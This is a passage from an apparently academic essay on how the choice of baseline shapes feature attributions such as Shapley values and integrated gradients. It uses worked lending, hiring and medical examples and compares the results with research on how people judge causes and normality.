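Merrick and Taly draw on the psychological observation that people explain a surprising outcome by contrasting it with one or more normal outcomes. They treat the model's outputs for the reference inputs as the normal outcomes, so the attributions explain why the model's output for a given input differs from them. Citing norm theory, they add that the right references depend on the context of the question and can differ between the person explaining and the person asking.

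Premise 4 needs something more, since it is about the features of the baseline. A baseline can have an ordinary output and very odd features. For example, someone with an income of 200 thousand dollars, a utilisation of 60 percent, five late payments and ten years of credit history scores

$$600 + 200 - 60 - 150 + 30 = 620$$

which is exactly the lender's cutoff. Compared with this person, the declined applicant's income gets −160, the credit history −15, and the late payment +120, because one late payment is better than five. The attributions correctly sum to −55. But few people would call a late payment a point in the applicant's favour, since they would not have thought of five late payments as the normal number.

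*The Explanation Game* includes a case study of a model that estimates the probability that an adult earns more than $50,000 a year. One person in the study has no capital gains, like over 90 percent of the people in the data. When the reference inputs came from a uniform distribution over all possible values, nearly every reference had some capital gain, and the person's lack of capital gains got an attribution of −0.79, almost the whole difference in output. When the reference inputs came from the data, it got −0.03.

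Premise 2 holds for any baseline, normal or not, so it cannot show that a baseline is normal. It shows only that the explanation takes the baseline's values for granted. Merrick and Taly accept this and allow references that are not normal. If grading software gives a student's work a B+, they suggest comparing it with work that got an A−, the next grade up. The A− is relevant because the student might have expected or wanted it, and it may be less common than the B+. The argument's conclusion should therefore be that a baseline stands in for the normal case when the person asking for the explanation would regard its values as normal.

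### A rare cause and a common cause

Shapley values may not match people's judgments even when the baseline reflects what usually happens. A small calculation tests this with two independent causes, a rare one present in 10 percent of cases and a common one present in 90 percent. In the case to be explained, both are present and the outcome occurs. The baseline is the whole population, so each missing feature takes the values it has there.

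The table gives the average output when some features come from the case and the rest from the population.

| Features from the case | Outcome requires both causes | Either cause is enough |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 1 − 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.91 |
| Only the rare cause | 0.9 | 1 |
| Only the common cause | 0.1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

If the outcome requires both causes, switching the rare cause first adds 0.9 − 0.09 = 0.81, and switching it second adds 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. The rare cause's Shapley value is the average, 0.855. The common cause adds 0.1 − 0.09 = 0.01 if switched first and 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 if switched second, so its Shapley value is 0.055. If either cause is enough, whichever is switched first adds 1 − 0.91 = 0.09 and the other adds nothing, so each has a Shapley value of 0.045.

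Icard and colleagues' formula adds how necessary a cause was to how sufficient it is, weighting each by the cause's normality. When the outcome requires both causes, the rare cause has a strength of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 and the common cause has a strength of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. When either cause is enough, necessity is 0 and sufficiency is 1, so the strength is 0.1 for the rare cause and 0.9 for the common one.

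| Structure | Cause | Shapley value | Causal strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both required | Rare | 0.855 | 0.99 |
| Both required | Common | 0.055 | 0.19 |
| Either enough | Rare | 0.045 | 0.10 |
| Either enough | Common | 0.045 | 0.90 |

Both measures score the rare cause higher when the outcome requires both causes. When either cause is enough, Shapley values score the two equally, while the formula scores the common one much higher.

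The source of the disagreement becomes visible when both measures have the same layout. Write $P(C)$ for the frequency of the cause, $\mathrm{nec}$ and $\mathrm{suf}$ for its necessity and sufficiency, and $e_0$ for the probability of the outcome without the cause when the other cause varies as usual. Then

$$\kappa = [1-P(C)]\,\mathrm{nec} + P(C)\,\mathrm{suf}$$

$$\phi = \tfrac{1}{2}[1-P(C)]\,\mathrm{nec} + \tfrac{1}{2}[1-P(C)]\,(\mathrm{suf} - e_0)$$

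where $\kappa$ is the causal strength and $\phi$ the Shapley value. In both, necessity counts for more when the cause is rare. But in the formula, sufficiency counts for more when the cause is common, and in the Shapley value it counts for less. The Shapley value also subtracts $e_0$, so a sufficient cause gets little if the outcome would probably have occurred anyway. In the either-enough case the population average is already 0.91, and completeness leaves only 0.09 to divide between the two causes.

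When Shapley values are computed against a population of independent features, the factor $1-P(C)$ multiplies the whole attribution, so a cause that raises the output always gets a larger attribution when it becomes rarer. They therefore cannot reproduce the experiments on abnormal deflation, in which ratings fell as the cause became rarer.

The agreement is also only partial when both causes are required. Here the Shapley value equals $\tfrac12[1-P(C)][1+P(A)]$, where $A$ is the other cause. It rises when $C$ becomes rarer (abnormal inflation) and falls when $A$ becomes rarer (supersession), as it should. But if normal causes have a probability of 0.8 and abnormal ones 0.1, inflation adds 0.63 when the other cause is normal and only 0.385 when it is abnormal. The formula gives 0.14 and 0.63, the reverse order, and the experiment by Gill and colleagues supported the formula's order. The order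 is also reversed for supersession, which subtracts 0.07 from a normal cause's Shapley value and 0.315 from an abnormal one's, while the formula gives 0.56 and 0.07.

People may have good reason to name the common cause when either cause is enough on its own. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025), by Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, models a speaker who picks the cause that would most help a listener control the outcome. It concludes that the speaker should cite the rare cause when the outcome requires both, and the common one when either is enough. This account is not independent of the causal strength formula, which Icard also worked on, but it predicts the same pattern from a different starting point.

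The mismatch matters for lenders such as the second one in the previous section, which declines anyone with a late payment or high utilisation. Suppose that 10 percent of its applicants have a late payment and 90 percent have high utilisation, independently. For an applicant with both, each feature gets an attribution of 0.045. A lender that read these numbers as causal judgments would report two equal and very small reasons, but most people would probably single out the high utilisation.

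### A hiring rule with two conditions

In a hiring example from Merrick and Taly, both features are required. A moving company's model recommends an applicant only if he is male and a good lifter. Half of the applicants are men who lift well, 40 percent are men who don't, and 10 percent are women who don't, so there are no women who lift well. The question is how much each feature contributed when the model recommends a man who lifts well.

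KernelSHAP, a widely used way of estimating Shapley values, fills in missing features from the population. With no features fixed, the average output is 0.5. Fixing "male" leaves it at 0.5, because half of all applicants lift well. Fixing "good lifter" raises it to 0.9, because 90 percent of applicants are men. Fixing both raises it to 1. Being male therefore adds 0 or 0.1, an average of 0.05, and being a good lifter adds 0.4 or 0.5, an average of 0.45.

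Merrick and Taly find this result counter-intuitive because the model treats its two features in the same way and the applicant meets both conditions, yet one feature gets nine times as much attribution as the other. They explain the difference by noting that being male is common in the population. If a baseline represents normality, this result is to be expected. Being male is normal among these applicants, as oxygen is in a forest, and lifting ability distinguishes the applicant from the rest. The causal strength formula ranks the features in the same order. When the frequency of being male is 0.9 and that of lifting well is 0.5, it gives being male a strength of 0.55 and lifting well a strength of 0.95.

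The example also shows a danger in treating what is common as background. The model rejects every woman, and an auditor would want its use of sex to stand out. Comparing this applicant with a woman who lifts well would reveal it most clearly, since being male would get an attribution of 1 and lifting would get 0. But the population contains no such woman, so she has no weight in the average. A uniform distribution over all four combinations does include her, and it gives each feature an attribution of 0.375.

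### Whether a baseline means absence

Sundararajan and colleagues, who invented integrated gradients, use the baseline to model the absence of a cause, and do not describe it as normal. They say that people who blame a cause implicitly compare the outcome with what would happen without it. For image classifiers, they recommend a black image as the baseline.

Baselines of absence and normality can lead to different explanations. Suppose a fire requires both a lit match and oxygen. If the baseline is absence, with neither present, each gets 1/2. If the baseline has oxygen but no match, because oxygen is normally present, the match gets 1 and the oxygen gets 0. People give the second answer.

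In medicine, defining "absence" has also turned out to require a normal case. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, study recordings of pressure in the oesophagus, where some disorders show up as missing pressure waves. A baseline of zeros resembles these missing waves, so it looks like a diseased recording. The factor $x_i - b_i$ is then close to zero in the region where the disease is, and the attribution highlights other regions.

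Geiger and colleagues propose three conditions for a medical baseline. It must give the model almost no evidence of the disease, be a plausible recording or image, and stay close to the patient's own. The baseline is in effect a healthy version of the patient's recording or image, and they generate it with two kinds of image-generating model. On three medical datasets, these baselines gave more faithful attributions than zeros, blurred inputs, random noise or an average over 50 training samples.

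Their theoretical argument starts from premise 2. If the healthy version differs from the patient's only in the diseased parts, using it as the baseline gives every other part zero attribution. They then prove that the attributions for another baseline can differ from this ideal by at most an amount that grows with that baseline's distance from the healthy version. But the ideal already assumes that health is the right comparison. The proof gives no reason to prefer a healthy baseline when the question is, say, what distinguishes this patient from others with the same disease.

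The objection is therefore right that the baseline originally represented absence, and some users still choose baselines to represent it. This does not defeat the argument, because the arithmetic is the same whatever the user intended. However, a baseline chosen to represent absence may not also represent normality. In the medical case, normality is also prescriptive, since a healthy patient is the standard even if most patients in the clinic are not healthy.

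### Whether Shapley values answer one contrastive question

In the question "why this rather than that?", the "that" is a normal case. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, accept that a full set of Shapley values can explain why the model returned this output rather than its average output. But they doubt whether this explanation means much, because there may be no possible case with the average output, so it may not be what anyone expected. In the hiring example, every applicant gets 0 or 1, so no applicant gets the average output of 0.5.

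Kumar and colleagues' deeper criticism concerns the individual attributions. A Shapley value is an average of changes in output, each of which comes from contrasting one hybrid input with another. Drawing on Tim Miller's survey of how people explain things, they object that people choose the contrasts that matter to them and don't average over every contrast available.

The second lender's rule shows the problem. Suppose the output is 1 for a refusal, the applicant has both faults, and the baseline has neither. If the late payment switches first, it changes the output from 0 to 1, and if it switches second, it changes nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives the late payment an attribution of 1/2. The late payment alone would have led to a refusal, but the lender would still have refused the applicant without it. We cannot learn either fact from the attribution of 1/2.

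Kumar and colleagues use an example from the philosopher Peter Lipton. Some beetles grow long wings if they live at a certain temperature and carry either of two mutations. When asked why a beetle has longer wings than one whose wings didn't change, people prefer to mention the temperature, which was necessary, over a mutation that the other mutation could have replaced. People prefer this even if they know which mutation the beetle has. Kumar and colleagues argue that this preference conflicts with dividing the outcome among the three factors, but they don't calculate the division. If the baseline has none of the factors and the beetle has both mutations, the temperature gets 2/3 and each mutation gets 1/6, which matches people's preference. If the beetle has only one mutation, the temperature and that mutation get 1/2 each, so the division doesn't favor the temperature as people do.

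People also look for causes partly to find where to intervene, and comparing with the average can mislead them. Kumar and colleagues take a model with one feature, $f(x) = 2-(x-1)^2$, where $x$ has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The average output is 0. Someone with a fairly high value, $x = 1$, gets an output of 2, so the feature's attribution is +2. The person might conclude that a still higher value would help, but the output is already at its maximum and any change would lower it.

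The criticism is sound where features interact, because a single attribution then corresponds to no single contrastive question. It doesn't matter for the first lender's linear score, where a late payment lowers the score by 30 points whatever the other features are, so every contrast gives the same answer and averaging loses nothing. Combining several questions does not by itself separate Shapley values from human judgment, since the causal strength formula also combines two, one about necessity and one about sufficiency. The difference is that the formula weights its questions by how normal the cause is, while the Shapley value weights them by the number of feature orderings in which each arises.

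### When the baseline changes during the calculation

Premise 2 concerns one fixed baseline and extends easily to an average over fixed baselines. A conditional baseline's reference cases, however, change as the calculation takes more features from the case. In the hiring example, the baseline begins with all applicants. Once "male" is fixed, it uses only men, 5/9 of whom lift well, and once "good lifter" is fixed, it uses only good lifters, all of whom are men. Being male then adds 5/9 − 1/2 if it is fixed first and 1 − 1 if it is fixed second, so its attribution falls to about 0.028. Lifting well gets about 0.472.

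Merrick and Taly show that no reference distribution can reproduce a conditional calculation in general, because a conditional baseline can give a non-zero attribution to a feature that the model ignores, and a fixed reference distribution never does. A conditional method has as many baselines as there are subsets of features, so one can no longer say that a feature "matches the baseline", and the argument in its numbered form does not apply. Kumar and colleagues describe practical problems with both ways of filling in features, but these criticisms do not restore a single standard of comparison.

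The idea of normality may still apply more loosely. In norm theory, an event brings its own standard to mind, and a person may well judge a good lifter against other good lifters. But that standard comes from the event as a whole, whereas a conditional calculation uses several standards for one event and averages the results. The psychological research gives no reason to think that people do this.

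### Models and events

Causal judgments concern events such as fires and missing pens, while an attribution describes how a model's output depends on its inputs. Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions*, show how much the two can differ. In their example, 90 percent of people will catch flu unless they get a flu shot, 9 percent will not catch it either way, and 1 percent will catch it either way. One person in ten gets the shot. Alice gets it and catches flu, so she belongs to the 1 percent, and the shot made no difference to her.

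A model that predicts flu from vaccination gives Alice, who had the shot, a risk of 0.01. The average risk is 0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.91 = 0.82, so the Shapley value of the shot is 0.01 − 0.82 = −0.81. This correctly explains the prediction, because the model predicts a lower risk for people who had the shot. But it is wrong as an explanation of why Alice caught flu, since the shot neither caused nor prevented her illness.

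Lee and colleagues propose counterfactual Shapley values, which explain the event. The calculation starts from everything known about the actual case, including its outcome. It replaces some variables with their values in another case drawn at random from the population, and works out what the outcome would then have been for the same individual. It averages over the random cases and the orders of replacement, as an ordinary Shapley calculation does. Alice would still have been ill without the shot, so the shot gets a value of zero.

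This requires much more knowledge. Lee and colleagues prove that, for yes/no variables, even complete data on how often each combination occurs give no information about a counterfactual Shapley value without assumptions about how the variables affect the outcome. In a credit decision, the lender already has part of this knowledge, because its own model turned the applicant's record into the score that led to the refusal. The model is one of the mechanisms behind the refusal, so an attribution can describe causes of the lender's decision. It gives no information about why the applicant paid late, and it would be a poor guide to why a borrower defaulted. The objection is much stronger for models that forecast events than for models that make decisions.

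### Causal normality

Lee and colleagues also hold that a good explanation should favor abnormal causes, a property they call causal normality and trace to norm theory. It compares two imagined worlds in which a variable affects the outcome in the same way and only the frequency of its values differs. If the variable raised the outcome, its attribution must be larger in the world where alternatives that would have given a lower outcome are more common. If it lowered the outcome, its attribution must be more negative in the world where alternatives that would have given a higher outcome are more common. The inequalities in their formal definition are reversed, apparently by mistake, since the proof and examples fit only the version described here.

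Their example is a forest fire that needs both lightning, which has a small probability $\varepsilon$, and oxygen, which has probability $1-\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this is the both-required case above. Because the two causes are independent and fully determine the outcome, the counterfactual Shapley values equal the values against the population: 0.855 for lightning and 0.055 for oxygen.

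Causal normality also applies to outcomes that either cause could produce alone, and in those cases it conflicts with the experiments. Suppose either of two causes is enough to produce the outcome, and the second has a frequency of 0.9. If the frequency of the first falls from 0.5 to 0.1, its counterfactual Shapley value rises from 0.025 to 0.045, as causal normality requires. The causal strength formula instead predicts that the first cause's strength falls from 0.5 to 0.1, and people's ratings of abnormal causes did fall in such cases. An attribution method that always satisfies causal normality therefore cannot reproduce this effect, called abnormal deflation. Lee and colleagues tested their method on image classifiers, mainly to check whether features with no effect got a value of zero. They did not test it against people's judgments about causes.

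Their framework accounts for what the listener already knows, which the simple population baseline leaves out. For example, a patient with asthma ends up in hospital after a hard workout. The workout is the better explanation for the doctor, who knows about the asthma, and the asthma is the better explanation for the gym partner, who knows about the workout. The listener's knowledge determines which alternative cases the calculation draws from, so a fact the listener already takes for granted becomes part of the baseline.

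Lee and colleagues also rate existing methods on causal normality. SHAP, the family of Shapley methods that Lundberg and Lee introduced, passes with qualifications. Integrated gradients fails, probably because its formula contains no frequencies. Against a fixed baseline with no late payments, the declined applicant's late payment receives an attribution of −30 whether one applicant in a hundred pays late or half do. A single baseline can represent which value is normal but not how normal it is. Averaging integrated gradients over a reference distribution takes the frequencies into account, because references that also have a late payment contribute nothing to that feature's attribution.

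## Zero, neutral and average inputs as baselines

A single-input baseline treats one value of each feature as needing no explanation. Common choices are all zeros, an input the user considers neutral, and the average of the data. Only the average directly represents what is statistically normal. Zeros usually represent absence, and a neutral input is one for which the model favors no answer.

### Zero as absence

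For an image, a baseline of zeros is usually a black picture. For a text, it is an empty text, or zeros in place of the numbers that represent each word inside the model. Neither contains anything to recognise, so any evidence for the model's answer has to come from the input being explained. Šarčević and Frid (2026), in *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models*, apply the same idea to recordings of the brain's electrical activity, taking a signal of zeros to represent "complete signal absence".

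Some methods with a built-in baseline also compare with zero. Koenen and Wright (2024) point out in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* that gradient × input, which multiplies a feature's gradient by its value, is one of them. Another is the basic form of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network and divides it among the units of each layer. The two methods give identical attributions in networks built from ReLU units, which turn negative numbers into zero and leave positive ones unchanged.

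A feature that matches the baseline gets an attribution of zero, so a black baseline gives black pixels no credit. In a photograph of a black dog on a lawn, the blackest parts of the coat get no attribution, while the grass may get a lot. Colour images store separate numbers for red, green and blue, so a pure red pixel also matches a black baseline on two of its three numbers. A white baseline has the same problem with white pixels, and any other single-colour baseline has it with pixels of that colour.

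Whether a black baseline is wrong to leave out a dog's black coat depends on the question. The omission is correct if someone asks what the photograph contains that a black picture lacks, but the coat may be the main part of the answer if they ask how the model recognised the dog. People leave oxygen out when they explain a forest fire because it is normally there, but they don't think of black as the normal state of a photograph.

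One way to remove the blind spot is to set every number in the baseline to black or white, whichever is further from the actual value. No pixel then matches the baseline, but the result looks like a harsh negative of the photograph. The dog is still visible in it, so it does not represent absence. Another option is a blurred copy of the picture, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. Smooth areas change little when blurred, so they tend to get little attribution, while edges and textures tend to get more. A blurred baseline therefore sets a local standard of normality by comparing each pixel with its surroundings. A baseline of random noise does not favour edges in this way, but some of its pixels will match the picture by chance, which creates new blind spots unless the user averages the attributions over many noise images.

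### What zero means for income or age

In a table of data, zero is often a value like any other. An applicant with zero late payments has a clean record, and one with zero income has nothing to repay a loan with. Lenders have no data on applicants aged zero, so a complex model's output for that age is a guess far outside the data. If integrated gradients used a zero baseline to explain a decision about a 40-year-old, it would add up gradients along a line from age 0 to age 40, and the hypothetical applicant would be a child for nearly half of it.

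The problem can be more serious in medicine. A blood sugar level of zero is fatal, but with a baseline of zeros, that reading would get an attribution of zero. Even if the model correctly predicted the patient's death, the explanation would leave out the cause.

For the invented lender, an applicant with zeros everywhere scores 600, the starting value. By the formula for a linear score, the declined applicant's attributions are the weights times the applicant's own values:

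| Feature | Applicant | Baseline | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands of dollars) | 40 | 0 | +40 |
| Card utilisation (percent) | 60 | 0 | −60 |
| Late payments | 1 | 0 | −30 |
| Credit history (years) | 5 | 0 | +15 |
| Score | 565 | 600 | −35 |

The leading reason is card utilisation, followed by the late payment. Income and credit history count in the applicant's favour, and with a zero baseline they could never count against anyone, because both have positive weights and neither can be negative. Even an income of 2 thousand dollars would get an attribution of +2. A lender that took its reasons from this baseline could never tell anyone that their income was too low or their credit history too short.

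The baseline applicant also combines two different standards. Having no late payments and an unused card meets the lender's ideal on those features, and may be fairly common. No income and no credit history is not an ideal, and is probably rare among applicants. The zero baseline therefore compares the applicant to good behaviour on late payments and utilisation, and to having nothing at all on income and credit history.

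The meaning of a zero baseline also depends on how the lender records its data. If the lender stored the unused share of the card limit instead of the used share, the applicant's value would be 40 instead of 60, the weight would be +1 instead of −1, and the starting value would be 500 instead of 600. Every applicant's score would stay the same, but the baseline would change from an unused card to one at its limit, and the applicant's attribution would change from −60 to +40. If the lender stored the year in which the credit history began, the baseline would be a history that began in the year 0, and an applicant whose record began in 2021 would get an attribution of −3 × 2021, or −6,063 points.

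In physics, zero sometimes has a fixed meaning. In *OperatorSHAP*, Stiller, Czaja and colleagues (2026) explain neural operators, which are networks that take a whole function as input, such as the temperature at every point of a plate, and predict how a physical system will develop. Their attributions divide the change in the prediction among regions of the input, starting from a baseline function, which they suggest setting to zero where applicable. An air speed of zero means the air is still, but zero temperature depends on the scale, and a plate at 0 °C is cold rather than without temperature. Stiller and colleagues also point out that inputs partly replaced by the baseline need not obey the physical constraints, since the attributions explain the network and not the physical system.

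### Inputs that leave the model undecided

A user can choose a baseline that leaves the model undecided instead of one that seems empty. Sundararajan and colleagues moved in this direction when they recommended a baseline with an output near zero. A black image may not have this property, because an image classifier has to divide its probability among the classes it knows for any picture, and may not do so evenly for a black one.

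*FRInGe* adopts Hanxiao Tan's 2023 proposal that "no information" should mean maximum entropy in the model's prediction. Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is, and it is highest when they are all equal. For a network with 1,000 classes, the reference is a prediction of 0.001 for each class. The method searches along a particular route for an input that produces this prediction, so the user no longer supplies a baseline image.

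The route lies among predictions, not among images. Let $p$ be the list of probabilities for the actual image and $q$ the even split. The square roots of any list of probabilities form a point on a sphere of radius 1, because their squares add up to 1. The shortest way over the sphere from $\sqrt{p}$ to $\sqrt{q}$ is an arc:

$$s(\alpha) = \frac{\sin((1-\alpha)\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,\sqrt{p} + \frac{\sin(\alpha\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,\sqrt{q}$$

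Here $\theta$ is the angle between the two points, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the actual prediction to 1 at the even split. Squaring the entries of $s(\alpha)$ turns them back into probabilities. With two classes and a fully confident prediction of (1, 0), the angle is 45 degrees and the halfway point is about (0.85, 0.15). On a straight line between the predictions, the halfway point would be (0.75, 0.25).

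The method starts from the actual image and changes the pixels a little at a time so that the network's prediction follows the points on the arc. It limits how far the prediction and the image may change in one step and penalises changes that make the image rougher. It adds up the gradients for the class it is explaining as it goes, then reverses the sign so that the attributions describe the change from the final image to the original.

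This makes the outcome the standard of comparison and leaves the features open. Merrick and Taly wanted explanations to contrast an output with normal outputs, and a reference among predictions does that directly. However, an output does not determine an input. For the invented lender, the nearest thing to an undecided output is the cutoff of 620, where the decision changes, and many different people have that score:

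| Feature | Applicant | Input A | Attribution against A | Input B | Attribution against B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 40 | 40 | 0 | 70 | −30 |
| Card utilisation | 60 | 35 | −25 | 35 | −25 |
| Late payments | 1 | 0 | −30 | 1 | 0 |
| Credit history | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Score | 565 | 620 | −55 | 620 | −55 |

The leading reason is the late payment when input A is the baseline and income when input B is. Both are possible because a neutral output fixes only the total of the attributions, so the baseline input has to be chosen some other way. *FRInGe* chooses it with a search procedure, and the result depends on the procedure's smoothness penalties and step limits. The paper acknowledges that the route depends on how the input is represented and that data other than images would need different penalties.

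The paper's tests of simpler versions show why the smoothness penalties matter. In one example, a version without them moved the network's prediction a long way towards an even split while the picture still looked much like the original. It changed the pixels in fine speckles, and the attributions were speckled too. An input that produces an evenly split prediction may therefore be the original picture with some noise that a person would barely notice. An explanation that uses such a baseline will highlight the noise, because that is the difference between the two pictures.

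The search can also stop before it reaches an even prediction. The paper measures the remaining gap by a quantity that is 0 for an exactly even prediction and at most 6.9 for a network with 1,000 classes. Without the limit on changes to the image, the average gap was 0.15 for ResNet-18 and 2.4 for the larger ResNet-50. A gap of 2.4 is what a prediction spread evenly over about 88 of the 1,000 classes would have. Limiting the changes generally made the gap larger but made the attributions add up more accurately. Completeness holds for the image that the search reaches, so the attributions can add up almost perfectly and still explain the difference from a prediction that is far from neutral.

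An even split is also a strange standard for a lender. Suppose that 5 percent of borrowers default. With no information about an applicant, the best estimate of the risk is 5 percent, and a prediction of 50 percent would indicate a very bad applicant. Against an even split, an applicant with a risk of 20 percent looks safe, although they are four times as likely to default as the average borrower. Maximum entropy represents ignorance only if there was no prior reason to expect one outcome more than another. *FRInGe* allows other references where knowledge of the field calls for them. For instance, a user can choose a tie between two classes, which makes the explanation a contrast between them.

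### Averages, open and hidden

A user who wants the baseline to represent a normal case may simply take the average of every feature. Many users do this without knowing it. Before training a neural network, engineers often standardise the data by subtracting each feature's average $m_i$ and dividing by its standard deviation $s_i$, a measure of how widely the values spread:

$$z_i = \frac{x_i - m_i}{s_i}$$

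A standardised value of 0 means that the original value was average. In a linear score the weight becomes $w_i s_i$, and the attribution against a baseline of zeros is

$$w_i s_i\,(z_i - 0) = w_i\,(x_i - m_i)$$

which is the attribution against the average in the original units. If the average income is 55 thousand dollars and the standard deviation is 20 thousand, the declined applicant's income of 40 becomes −0.75, the weight becomes 20, and the attribution is −15. The software may report a baseline of zeros, but the applicant's income has been compared with 55 thousand dollars.

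The same thing can happen with pictures. Many image networks first subtract the average colour of their training images, so an input of zeros is a flat grey picture. For brain recordings, Šarčević and Frid standardised each of the 19 channels using the average and standard deviation of the training data, so their signal of zeros is also the average signal. Brain signals swing above and below zero, and the swings cancel out over many recordings, leaving a nearly flat line. This is a reasonable way to represent absence, but it doesn't resemble any real person's brain signal.

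The average of all applicants to the invented lender has an income of $55,000, a card utilisation of 50 percent, one late payment and nine years of credit history. This average applicant scores 602.

| Feature | Applicant | Average applicant | Attribution against zeros | Attribution against the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 40 | 55 | +40 | −15 |
| Card utilisation | 60 | 50 | −60 | −10 |
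| Late payments | 1 | 1 | −30 | 0 |
| Credit history | 5 | 9 | +15 | −12 |
| Score | 565 | 602 | −35 | −37 |

The totals are almost the same, but the explanations are very different. Income changes from the strongest point in the applicant's favour to the strongest point against, and credit history also changes sign. Utilisation was the leading reason against the applicant with the zero baseline, but it is now the weakest of the three features that count against them. The late payment now has an attribution of zero because one late payment is average.

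That last result is the clearest case of a baseline acting as a standard of normality. The average applicant also loses 30 points for a late payment, so the late payment explains none of the difference between the two applicants. It still matters to a reader who wants to know what to avoid in future, because the average applicant scores 18 points below the cutoff and the lender would decline that person too.

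The average baseline has a clear advantage over zeros because its attributions stay the same under the change of records described above. If the lender stores the unused share of the card limit, the applicant has 40 percent and the average is 50 percent, so the attribution is 40 − 50 = −10, as before. The same holds for any change that only shifts or rescales a feature. It does not hold for nonlinear changes, such as replacing income with its logarithm, because the average of the logarithms is not the logarithm of the average.

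### When the average describes nobody

An average value may not be typical. If half of the other applicants have no late payments and half have two, the average is one. A declined applicant with one late payment then gets an attribution of zero for that feature because the value matches the baseline, even though no other applicant has exactly one. For a feature with two possible values, such as owning or renting a home, the average is a fraction that no applicant can have. Koenen and Wright note more generally that a set of feature averages may not resemble anything in the data.

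This problem does not show up with a linear score, because the output for the average applicant equals the average output. That is generally not true of other models. Suppose the lender took off 60 points for two or more late payments and nothing for one. The average applicant, with one late payment, would lose no points, but the real applicants would lose 30 on average, since half of them would lose 60. The declined applicant's single late payment would therefore get an attribution of 0 against the average applicant, but +30 when averaged over comparisons with each real applicant.

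Skewed data cause a milder form of the same problem. A few very high incomes can pull the average well above what most people earn. If the median income is 42 thousand dollars, using it as the baseline income changes the attribution to the declined applicant's income from −15 to −2. Credit history, at −12, then becomes the main reason for the decision.

In Bear and Knobe's experiments, the amounts that people called normal usually lay between the average and the ideal, which suggests a further adjustment to the baseline. People who know that the average applicant has one late payment, and that the ideal is none, might regard half a late payment as about normal. The applicant's one late payment would then get −15, as much as income, instead of zero.

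A baseline of zeros causes a different problem when the data are mostly zeros. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* explains judgments about film reviews using the internal state of GPT-2 Small, a small language model. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, rewrites that state as 32,768 features, and about 87 percent of the feature values are zero. For integrated gradients and gradient × input, the paper uses the average of 100 training reviews as the baseline, because with a baseline of zeros, gradient × input would give every feature whose value is zero an attribution of zero.

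With a zero baseline, only active features get an attribution, which may be the right result by the standard of normality. If a feature is inactive in 87 percent of reviews, its inactivity is part of the background. Suppose the feature has the value 1 in the other 13 percent. Its average is then 0.13, a value it never takes. With the average as the baseline, the feature gets −0.13 times its weight when it is inactive and 0.87 times its weight when it is active. Attributions then reflect the absence of a feature, which they don't with a zero baseline, but every review's explanation also contains thousands of small attributions for the absence of rare features.

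### How much the results move

The most direct measurement comes from *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*. In it, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) explained how the network ResNet-18 classified 500 images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They scored each set of attributions with two procedures. Insertion adds an image's pixels in order of attribution and records how fast the network's confidence in its answer rises. Deletion removes the pixels in the same order and records how fast the confidence falls. The final score is the insertion result minus the deletion result, so a higher score means the attributions ranked the influential pixels nearer the top.

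The test used three baselines (a zero image, the average of each colour channel, and a blurred copy of the picture) and three methods. Plain integrated gradients follows a straight line from the baseline to the picture. Guided integrated gradients departs from that line by first changing the pixels with the smallest gradients. Kim and colleagues' spectral version splits the difference between picture and baseline into components and adds the coarse ones before the fine ones.

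| Method | Zero | Average | Blurred | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain integrated gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 | 0.147 |
| Guided integrated gradients | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 | 0.078 |
| Spectral integrated gradients | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 | 0.032 |

The plain method's score almost doubles when a blurred baseline replaces the zero image. Each of the three methods has a different best baseline, so the table doesn't support any general ranking of baselines. But a comparison of methods can depend heavily on the baseline. The spectral method leads the plain one by 0.189 with a zero image and by 0.010 with a blurred baseline. The spectral method usually does best in the paper's main results, which use a zero baseline for plain integrated gradients. Kim and colleagues conclude that their method is robust to the baseline. That is fair for this test, but the test covers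 one network and the table has no margins of error.

Koenen and Wright used simulated tabular data, so they knew the true effect of every feature. In their opening example, one feature has an average of 2, and each one-unit increase in it raises the outcome by one unit. Its attributions average about 2 with a zero baseline and about 0 with a baseline of feature averages. In the main simulations, they trained networks on data with 12 features, repeated each setting 200 times, and measured how closely a feature's attributions followed its true effects across 1,000 test cases. A zero baseline did well on standardised data. It did worse, and less consistently, when they left the data unscaled or divided each feature by its largest absolute value, and the shortfall grew as the effects became less linear. Using feature averages as the baseline corrected most of this shortfall.

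They conclude that much of the widely reported disagreement between attribution methods comes from differences in baselines, not quality. The simulations support this only for simple data, without correlated features or interactions.

Their measure is a correlation, so it also ignores any constant added to all the attributions of a feature. Changing the baseline in the lender's linear score adds such a constant, because it shifts the attribution $w_i(x_i - b_i)$ by the same amount for every applicant. Zeros and averages would both get a correlation of 1, although one makes utilisation the declined applicant's leading reason and the other makes it income. In a separate simulation, Koenen and Wright ranked 20 features by the size of their attributions to see whether the ten that mattered ranked highest. The constant does affect this ranking, and a single average baseline did noticeably worse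 than methods that average over many baselines.

The study of brain recordings found more stability. Šarčević and Frid trained a network to tell 70 patients with depression from 70 healthy people, and report high agreement between integrated gradients' rankings of the 19 channels under different baselines. The evidence is thin, though, because they show the agreement only in a chart, and the paper is inconsistent about which baselines were compared. Its methods section describes a zero baseline and a baseline of random noise, while its results mention a zero baseline and baselines specific to each person. They also dropped the signs of the attributions and averaged over time, people and repeated training runs before ranking the channels, so the explanation of a single recording could change a good deal without affecting the ranking.

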